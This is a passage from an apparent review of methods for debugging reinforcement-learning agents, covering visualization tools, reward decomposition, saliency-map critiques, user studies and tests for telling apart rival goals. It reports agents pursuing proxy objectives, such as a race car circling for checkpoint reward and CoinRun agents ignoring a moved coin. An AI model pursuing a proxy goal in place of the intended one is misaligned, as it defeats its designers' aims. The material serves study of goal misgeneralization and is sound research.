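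A flawed objective may produce no TD error at all, because the agent driving the race car in circles forever can predict its rewards perfectly. Another of Vizarel's displays is more useful in this case because it plots each part of the reward as a separate line. For the looping car, the line for the checkpoint would jump to 1 on every fourth step while the line for finishing stayed at zero.

Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024), in *RLInspect*, track the training process itself. Their tool plots the states visited, the size of the network's updates, the variation in rewards, and how much the policy changes from one update to the next. It also calculates the agent's "confidence" by converting the Q-values for a state into probabilities *p* with a standard formula called softmax:

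confidence = 1 − entropy = 1 + Σ *p* log *p*,

where the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. Confidence is 0 if all actions are equally probable and 1 if one action is certain.

A sound agent's confidence can be near 0 even after it has learned, although Kalra and colleagues argue that it should approach 1. On the race track without a checkpoint, driving on from the start returns 9.14, and standing still for one step first returns 9.04. An agent that knows these values exactly makes the right choice every time, yet its confidence is only about 0.002. Multiplying every reward by 100 raises the confidence to 0.998 without changing the best policy. The measure is therefore more useful for noticing a sudden change during training than for judging a finished agent.

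Kalra and colleagues found such a change while training an agent to balance a pole on a cart. Confidence began to fall at about episode 650, the policy started changing more between updates, and the rewards became more variable. They blamed vanishing gradients, which occur when the signals that adjust the network shrink almost to zero. But the gradients vanished in episodes 666 to 672, after the problems had started, and tiny gradients would normally make a policy change less. The researchers could use the tool to see when the training went wrong, but the cause remained uncertain.

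The more recent *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool that lets testers search for video clips of an agent. The user chooses from menus how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. The tool then translates these choices into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In the game Frogger, where an agent sometimes moved backwards for no apparent reason, a user could request clips in which it did so while the road ahead was clear. The version for a driving game allows 30,000 different queries.

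| Tool | What it displays | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPvis | Distributions of named variables over time | Unrealistic simulation, missing or unexpected variation | Anything the simulator doesn't record |
| DQNViz | Sequences of actions and rewards | Hesitation and repeated loops | Patterns nobody searches for |
| ReLVis | Squiggles for runs under different settings | Different strategies under different rewards | Differences lost in the projection |
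| Vizarel | Stored experience, TD errors and parts of the reward | Poor value estimates, reward from the wrong source | A fault inside a single part of the reward |
| RLInspect | States, policy changes and gradients during training | Unstable training, too little exploration | Stable training towards the wrong objective |
| ASQ-IT | Clips that match a query | Odd behaviour in stated circumstances | Behaviour missing from the clip library |

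Few of these tools have had a controlled test. In a survey reported in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, 2020), people who use reinforcement learning gave Vizarel an average of 7.5 out of 10 when asked if it would help them find bugs. The survey was still in progress, and Deshpande left a comparison with existing tools for later. Amitai and colleagues compared ASQ-IT with a fixed selection of clips. Participants with some knowledge of AI did better at a debugging task with ASQ-IT, and they formed and rejected their own hypotheses about the agent.

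People's preferences are a poor substitute for such tests. In Muslimani and colleagues' reward-selection study, 73% of participants liked the version with an added plot best, although the plot barely improved their choices.

### Maps of where an agent goes

A state-visit map colours each state by the share of recorded steps an agent spends there, which can make a bad objective easy to spot. If the race car only circles, the four states on its loop each account for a quarter of the steps, and the finish line stays blank.

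The same map can also make a rare behaviour look common. Suppose nine runs out of ten finish in ten steps, and the tenth circles until a time limit of 1,000 steps. The circling run supplies 1,000 of the 1,090 steps, so 92% of the map's colour comes from behaviour that occurs in 10% of the runs. Giving each run equal weight corrects this, but makes it harder to see how long the car was stuck. Neither version shows the order of events, so a loop looks the same whether the car drives it clockwise or anticlockwise.

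A blank area is also ambiguous, because the policy may avoid those states, they may be unreachable under any policy, or the sample may have missed them by chance. Deshpande and colleagues advise recording enough rollouts to cover the state space. Starting some runs inside the blank area is a more direct check, if the simulator allows it.

A map of a replay buffer doesn't describe what the finished agent does, because the buffer contains steps taken by earlier versions of the policy, including random exploration. Kalra and colleagues plot exploratory steps separately from steps on which the agent used what it had learned. They also found that the states their agent trained on were distributed much like the other states it had encountered, and concluded that it could predict accurately across all of them. That conclusion would not cover states the agent had never encountered, and their plots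 suggested that it had explored too little.

### How projections can mislead

Most states have more than two variables, so a program has to compress them to draw a map. RLInspect and ReLVis use a form of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Those directions may have little to do with the agent's decisions.

Suppose a race car's state consists of two coordinates, each spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a flag that is 1 if the car has collected the checkpoint and 0 if not. Each coordinate has a variance of about 833, while the flag's variance is at most 0.25. If the flag is unrelated to the car's position, the two-dimensional map keeps more than 99.9% of the total variance but loses the flag completely. A car that turns left before collecting the checkpoint and right afterwards will seem to behave inconsistently at the same point on the map. Rescaling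 the variables to equal variance doesn't solve the problem, because variance then gives no good basis for dropping one rather than another.

Other maps start from a network's internal activity rather than the raw state. In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor made early such maps for deep Q-networks that play Atari games. They proposed using the maps to debug how a game begins and ends, and to spot networks that rely too much on the displayed score. *DRLViz* (2019), which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among the interfaces for experts, applies a related idea to an agent's memory.

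Zahavy and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar points close together. It often produces neat clusters, but the distances between them may mean little. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal criticise such maps as unstable because they depend on the number of states and the random seed. They also say that in Atari games with a fixed scene, the clusters tend to reflect similar pixels rather than similar meaning. They instead used Procgen, a set of games with varied levels, and looked for clusters that correspond to behaviour, such as making small jumps.

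A tester who finds an interesting cluster can redraw the map with a different seed and a different sample of states. If the cluster appears again, the tester can then check the original variables and recordings to see what its members have in common. In the race-car example, colouring the points by the checkpoint flag would show that the map made the agent look inconsistent.

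## Explaining single decisions

A fan chart or a map of visited states can show a tester that an agent behaves oddly, but not why it turned left at a particular moment. A policy may make thousands of choices in one run, so the tester also has to decide which to examine.

### Choosing which moments to inspect

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a program that selects the moments automatically. It runs the agent in simulation and gives each state an importance score, the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values there:

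*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*).

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes an agent's behavior with short clips around its most important states, those where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. The clips show the tester what led up to each choice and what followed. In the experiments, it kept five 40-step clips from 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man. Such a summary could consist of five nearly identical escapes from a ghost, so a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen and keeps the more important of the two.

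Amir and Amir tested the summaries on 40 people, who chose which of two Pac-Man agents should play for them. The agents differed only in how long they had trained. The odds of choosing the better one were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips misled people because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the basic version on the hardest comparison. All the agents had the same reward, so these results are about judging an agent's skill and don't show that a summary helps anyone notice a wrong objective.

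The score also depends on the worst available action, even if no sensible agent would take it. Suppose a race car can steer left for a return of 10, steer right for 9.9 or hit a wall for −100. The importance is 110, although choosing between left and right changes the return by only 0.1. In another state, the three returns are 10, 4 and 3. The importance is only 7, although a wrong turn would lose more than half the return. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) subtracts the second-best Q-value instead of the worst, which gives 0.1 and 6 and reverses the ranking of the two states. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that high-scoring states can be obvious ones, such as Pac-Man standing right beside food.

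A more serious problem for debugging is that the Q-values come from the agent under test. If the car has never learned that a bend is dangerous, its Q-values there will be nearly equal, and the summary will probably leave out the bend where it crashes. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the selected clips as representative of an agent's best performance, and looks for other moments that reveal the agent's limitations. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents. They also point out that a summary doesn't show how often each situation arises, so a viewer may give too much weight to a rare event. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard point of comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study of written summaries.

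### A separate value for each part of the reward

Once the tester has picked a moment, the Q-values show which action the agent ranks highest but not why. A car may swerve because the new line is faster or because an obstacle is ahead, and a single Q-value for each action doesn't distinguish the two. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the reward into named parts and have the agent learn a separate Q-value for each. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

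Suppose a lander can fire its left or right engine, and its reward has parts for fuel, landing and crashing.

| Action | Fuel | Landing | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −2 | 8 | −1 | 5 |
| Right | −1 | 9 | −4 | 4 |
| Left minus right | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |

Left scores 1 higher overall because its advantage of 3 on crashing outweighs its disadvantages on fuel and landing, which total 2. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages a minimal sufficient explanation. Here, that set contains only the crash term. With a dozen reward parts, this set is much easier to read than the full row of differences.

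The tester can then check the crash term. If a crash costs 100 and there is no discounting, the estimates of −1 and −4 correspond to crash probabilities of 1% and 4%. In a thousand simulated landings after each action, the lander should crash about 10 times after firing left and 40 times after firing right. If it crashes about 10 times in both cases, the Q-values are wrong, and firing right is better by 2. If the counts match the estimates but the designers still dislike the choice, they should look at the reward's weights.

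The parts have to describe the same future, which depends on how the agent learns them. After each step, the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues finds the action *a*⁺ with the highest total in the next state, then moves every part's Q-value towards

*r*꜀ + γ*Q*꜀(*s*′, *a*⁺),

where *c* is the part. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. An older method lets each part assume its own best next action. On a small grid, an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The treasure part assumed that the agent would take the treasure next, and the gold part assumed that it would go and collect gold. Taking the treasure ended the run, so the agent could not do both from there, but the total counted both.

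In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards almost entirely determined the choices of agents that landed well. Near the pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most, the terms for speed and distance decided whether the agent fired its main engine. But potential-based shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, as in the corridor, so its terms should cancel when a tester compares two actions. If they don't, either the shaping isn't potential-based or the estimates are inaccurate.

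The separate values also exposed a training error. Some parts of the reward could only be negative, yet the agent trained with the older method had large positive Q-values for them. The researchers traced these to the optimizer, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. A tester can automatically check for Q-values with an impossible sign.

A reward table alone is a poor guide to which rewards drive an agent's choices. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition*, one Pac-Man agent received 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. It concentrated on normal pills, presumably because there were so many of them. Reward decomposition can't reveal an outcome that isn't part of the reward, and designers have to build the decomposition into the agent before training. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extended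 the method to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value estimate together, and used it to help redesign agents.

### Displaying expected outcomes

A Q-value can also be broken up by future state. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) trains a "belief map" alongside the Q-values. For each starting state and action, the map records how often the agent should expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way, but counts visits instead of rewards. If both start at zero, the Q-value exactly equals the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.

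For the looping race car with a discount of 0.99, the map would contain 24.6 discounted visits to the checkpoint and none to the finish line. With a reward of 1 per checkpoint and 10 per finish, that gives the Q-value of 24.6. Repeated finishes could produce the same Q-value, but the map shows that all of it comes from predicted visits to the checkpoint.

Yau and colleagues prove that testers can't, in general, use the Q-values after training to recover what an agent learned to expect. In their example, two routes both give a return of 2, so a tester can't tell from the value at the start which one the agent learned to take. A tester with a simulator can still run the trained policy forward, but that shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect.

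A blackjack example shows the difference between a belief map and a forward simulation. One agent learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands. Its belief map greatly overstated the chance of going bust after drawing a card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. A forward simulation deals fair cards, so it wouldn't reveal the skewed experience behind the decision. The fix here is to collect more varied hands, not to change the reward.

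The method works best in small environments that people can draw. For deep networks, Yau and colleagues train a second network to estimate the map, which then no longer matches the Q-values exactly. They warn that a wrong map could lead people to make unnecessary or harmful repairs. Researchers have still adopted both kinds of decomposition. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain behaviour by expected states and 10 that explain it by expected rewards.

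### Saliency maps and the stories people tell about them

Researchers also draw saliency maps for the decisions of agents that play from a screen. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small patch of the current frame at a time and measure how much the network's output changes. If π(*I*) is the list of action scores for the original frame and π(*I*′) the list for the blurred one, the saliency of that patch is

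*S* = ½‖π(*I*) − π(*I*′)‖².

The method squares the change in each action's score, adds up the squares and halves the total. It also makes a similar map for the agent's estimate of future reward.

Their Pong agent often won with a shot that its computer opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. The saliency map showed that, while the agent prepared the shot, its choices were sensitive to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. However, the blur affected only the current frame, and the network also carried information forward from earlier ones, so the agent may have already stored the ball's position and speed. Changing the opponent's behaviour would better test whether the sequence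 was fixed.

Researchers seldom tested the explanations they drew from saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

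Atrey and colleagues recommend rewriting each claim so that it could turn out false. It should name the salient object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and the resulting behaviour. The tester then changes the game, for instance by moving an object, and checks whether the saliency and the behaviour change as predicted. Changing the game is better than changing pixels because it produces images that the agent could encounter. Michaud and colleagues' artificial grids served a similar purpose for reward models.

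They tried this on three claims about agents in Breakout and in Amidar, a maze game with enemies:

- **The Breakout agent aims at tunnels in the wall.** The tunnel was bright on the saliency map. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its position, and a mirror image of the scene did not produce a mirror image of the map.
- **The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to find its way.** The researchers froze the score, reset it, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The map therefore didn't reveal how the agent used the score.
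- **The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies.** The researchers had noticed that enemies seemed brighter when they were close. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

These tests cover two games and one training algorithm, so they don't show how often explanations based on saliency maps are wrong elsewhere. They also don't show that the maps measured sensitivity incorrectly. The Breakout network was sensitive to that tunnel in that frame, but the researchers had no grounds for extending the claim to tunnels in general. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Six years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described the use of saliency maps on agents as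 mainly exploratory and proposed a more systematic way to measure attention patterns.

### What people gain from explanations

An accurate explanation can still fail to help the person reading it. User studies measure several kinds of help, and an explanation that provides one may not provide the others. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for example, describes a randomised 70-person study with separate hypotheses about satisfaction, trust, mental effort and recognising the cause of a failure. A survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning found that only 16 included a user study.

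*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a large early experiment with 124 people who had no training in AI. The participants watched an agent choose targets in a small strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice before seeing it. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the separate parts of the Q-values, and one saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

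People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who didn't was also significant (p = 0.012), but the corresponding difference for saliency maps was not (p = 0.086).

Better descriptions did not consistently improve predictions. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions. At three of them, people who saw both explanations did worst and people who saw none did best. Some participants with both explanations tried to take all the information into account, while those with no explanation got the right answer from a simple rule such as attacking the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018)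 had earlier found that saliency maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do.

Anderson and colleagues' agent also had a real fault, which they called "paranoia". Its Q-values included large penalties for damage to friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, because its learning method estimated the value of its behaviour during training, when it still attacked friends at random. Only eight of the 124 participants pointed this out. All eight had seen the bars, so the bars made the fault visible, but most people who saw them still missed it. The researchers hadn't asked anyone to look for faults, and a tester who was looking might do better. The debugging task on which people did better with ASQ-IT's searchable clips is more direct evidence about finding faults, although it tested a different kind of tool.

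None of these tests asked people to identify the agent's goal. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a researcher could read hundreds of explanations of single actions and still not see what the goal is. It proposes asking people to pick the agent's goal from a list. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 100 people recruited online ("XRL" means explainable reinforcement learning).

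Researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each kind. Guessing would give 25% correct.

| What people saw | Correct goal | Correct when confident or very confident |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% of 271 answers |
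| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% of 180 answers |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% of 220 answers |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% of 188 answers |

With 400 answers for each explanation, guessing would usually produce between 21% and 29% correct answers, so the bottom two rows are indistinguishable from chance. Both of those explanations concern only the next action, while the two that did better cover a longer stretch of time. Only the video beat chance for every goal. But the video shows the agent playing, and no comparison group watched ordinary footage, so the result may be due more to seeing the agent's behaviour than to how the program chose the clip.

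Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were confident or very confident in nearly half of their answers about saliency maps, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. Only 21% of the most confident answers were right when the explanation described the next action. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not predict their accuracy either. Towers and colleagues report the same pattern of high confidence and poor performance in two earlier studies that used agents with different rewards. Amir and Amir had found a milder mismatch, in which HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate on one comparison without making them more confident.

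Several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, and professional testers might do better. But a tester who suspects a wrong objective rarely has a list of four candidates that is certain to include the right one. Of the four agents, the one that tried to lose a life is the closest to a badly specified system. Participants shown saliency maps most often mistook it for the agent that eats dots. Participants shown reward forecasts identified it 50.5% of the time, because it was the only agent whose predicted rewards were negative. They were close to chance on the other three.

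## Telling apart goals that agree in training

The four Ms. Pac-Man agents had different goals and played differently, so people watching them had some evidence of each agent's goal. Often, though, different goals lead to the same moves in every situation the agent trained in. Footage from training then cannot show which goal the agent pursues, however well a program selects or explains the clips.

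### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles that kill on contact. Collecting the coin gives the only reward. A level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

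Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end. Shah and colleagues later repeated the experiment and got the same result.

The 2023 paper *CoinRun* reports another repetition, in which the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with the coin moved. A simple script that kept moving or jumping to the right collected it in 55.50%, because anything that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage may come from dodging monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

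Small variations in the coin's position during training changed how agents behaved. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents went for it much more often. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

### What each run is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a run should change a tester's mind. To update the odds of goal A against goal B, the tester multiplies them by

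P(run | the agent seeks A) ÷ P(run | the agent seeks B).

When the coin is at the far right, "reach the coin" and "go right" predict the same moves, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Even a million such training runs would leave the odds between the two goals unchanged.

Suppose a tester moves the coin away from the right-hand end, and the agent follows its own goal in 90% of runs and does what the other goal recommends in the other 10%. Each run to the right-hand end then multiplies the odds for "go right" by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and each run to the coin divides them by 9. If the agent goes to the right-hand end in nine runs out of ten, the odds for "go right" rise by a factor of 9⁸, about 43 million. If the tester began a million to one in favour of the coin, because the designers rewarded reaching it, the tester should now favour "go right" by 43 to 1.

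The result depends heavily on the agent's skill. If a coin-seeking agent would miss a moved coin and run to the end 40% of the time, the same ten runs favour "go right" by only about 250 to 1. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, but ten runs through one level, with the coin on the same awkward ledge, may all fail for the same reason.

Coin counts need similar care. Suppose a coin-seeker would collect 90% of moved coins and an agent that goes right would collect 55% by accident. Each coin collected then favours "reach the coin" by a factor of 1.6, while each coin missed favours "go right" by a factor of 4.5. If an agent collects 59 coins in 100 levels, the evidence favours "go right" by over 100 trillion to 1.

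Even these odds don't show that the agent's goal is "go right", because they compare only two candidates. In training the coin always lay beside the end wall, so the agent may have learned to head for the wall. "Reach the wall" and "go right" both predict that the agent will run past a moved coin, so seeing it do that doesn't change the odds between them. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by letting the character walk through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, which is strong evidence against "reach the wall". But an agent that tries to get as far as possible from its starting point would also walk through the wall.

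### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) automates this kind of reasoning by looking for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called degeneracy a key issue, meaning that many reward functions, some of them useless, fit the same policy.

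A reward of zero everywhere fits any observed behavior, since it makes every policy equally good. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that further experiments never rule it out.

Other candidate rewards are harder to rule out because they explain the same behavior. Suppose an agent chooses by applying softmax to its Q-values, and in one state it goes right 73% of the time and left 27%. The Q-value for going right must then be higher by ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1. But that difference may come from the immediate reward, from later rewards, or from both. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that for any value function, there is a reward that fits the observed behavior. Observing a second agent with the same reward and a different discount factor can determine the reward up to a constant, but only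 under certain conditions.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reports that several rewards may fit even unlimited data equally well. This ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to compute a good policy, provided those rewards have the same best policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

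The ambiguity in CoinRun is harmful because the rival rewards have different best policies once the coin moves. Observing the agent in more environments can reduce such ambiguity. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learning program chooses a sequence of environments for an expert to act in, to learn more about the expert's reward.

### Mistaking skill or beliefs for goals

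New environments are much less informative if the observer doesn't know how well the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which is whatever converts the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. They give three extreme explanations that fit every policy:

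- The agent has a reward of zero and follows the policy regardless.
- The agent gets 1 for each action that the policy takes, and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent loses 1 for each of those actions, and always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because these three are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't come from behaviour alone. Their paper is about human preferences, and someone testing an artificial agent is in a better position because they know how it was trained and can test its skills one at a time.

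One level in the paper *CoinRun* shows why those skill tests are needed. The agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lies behind it, to the left. An agent with no interest in the coin would do this, but so would one that wanted the coin and had never learned to turn back.

Differences in belief can also look like differences in goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how far a competent agent's behaviour in one environment determines its choices in another. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows how well each works. In their example, the first succeeds in 40% of patients and the second in 60%. The patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data but disagree about what happens next:

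| Situation | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the new drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the new drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% |

An AI that has learned model 2 will switch to the first treatment, and one that has learned model 1 won't, although both have the goal of curing as many patients as possible. A tester who saw the switch might wrongly conclude that the AI had a different goal all along.

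### A procedure for testing rival goals

A tester can reduce these confusions by working in a fixed order:

1. List the goals that would have earned a high reward in training. Candidates include anything that regularly accompanied the reward, such as a place, a colour, a nearby object or an intermediate step.
2. For each pair of goals, find a situation in which they recommend different actions.
3. Write down what each goal predicts there, then run the agent many times in varied versions of that situation.
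4. Check separately that the agent has the skills each goal would require.

For CoinRun, four levels are enough to separate four goals:

| Level | Reach the coin | Reach the end wall | Go right | Get away from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | Right-hand end |
| Coin halfway along | Coin | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | Right-hand end |
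| End wall that lets the agent through, no coin | No prediction | Stops at the wall | Goes through | Goes through |
| Start at the right-hand end, coin at the left | Goes left | Stays | Stays | Goes left |

The last level requires the agent to go left, which it may never have learned to do. The tester can check whether it can by building a level with the coin at the right-hand end as usual, but where the only route there requires going left partway. If the agent gets stuck in that level, its failure to fetch a coin on the left is weak evidence about its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly measure how well an agent navigates before testing whether a useless key distracts it.

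A program can help with the list. The method in *CoinRun* examines unlabelled images from the new levels and constructs two rewards that both fit the training data. A person then sees one high-scoring image for each reward and picks the right reward. After some further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two rewards, without a person's choice. The algorithm belongs to Aligned AI, a company whose staff co-wrote the paper, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works on other tasks.

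### Searching for levels that separate goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for informative levels without first listing the rival goals. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for a proxy goal is not best for the true goal. On such levels, an agent that follows the proxy tends to have high regret, meaning that its return is well below the best possible. A program can therefore search for high-regret levels and train the agent on them.

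Levels that distinguish between the goals have little effect on ordinary training when they are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of all levels, and the return on any level is between 0 and 1. Failing all of them lowers an agent's average return by at most 0.01, so a learner that stops within 0.01 of the best average may never correct the mistake.

A simulated mouse was trained to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. With ordinary training, it kept going to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold, while 1% was enough in a third task, with cheese on a dish. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The best of them, which calculated the highest possible return exactly, worked well in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

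Calculating that return exactly is rarely possible. When the method estimated it using the best run so far, the method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, probably because good runs on the distinguishing levels were so rare. High regret may also mean that the agent lacks skill, so a tester still has to look at what the agent did. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels it finds.

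### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent trained on several tasks may have goals from more than one of them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

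Training had never required the agents to choose between two such objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, colour mattered more than shape. The agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A tester therefore can't assume that agents always favour the same kind of feature.

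Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage of training. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, suppose that level is 4 and all features start at 0. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 2 each. A red ring then starts with a value of 2, so training on it raises "red" to 3 and "ring" to only 1. The agent would now choose a black cross over a black ring, even though its most recent goal was a red ring.

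The full model lets some features gain value faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect another. It predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training, although it was fitted only to agents with one. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one kind of network, so the preference for shape may not hold for other systems.

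### Measures of goal-directed behaviour

A tester may also want to know whether any goal explains the behaviour. In a grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared the hypothesis that a policy is an "agent", which pursues a goal, with the hypothesis that it is a "device", which does not. When a policy kept going to the goal's old position, its trajectory was about 8 million times more probable under the agent hypothesis. When a policy got stuck after its starting position changed, the probability that it was an agent was only 7%. The comparison distinguished a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but the grid world was small enough to list every possible goal square.

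MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It shows how much better a tester can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* actions, it is the highest value, over all settings of β, of

average of [ln π_β(action taken) − ln(1/*n*)],

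where π_β is a softmax policy for that goal. The number β represents skill. At 0 the policy acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A clumsy agent can still get a positive score because the measure allows for imperfect skill. But β can also be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a minus sign if a tester needs to distinguish seeking from avoiding.

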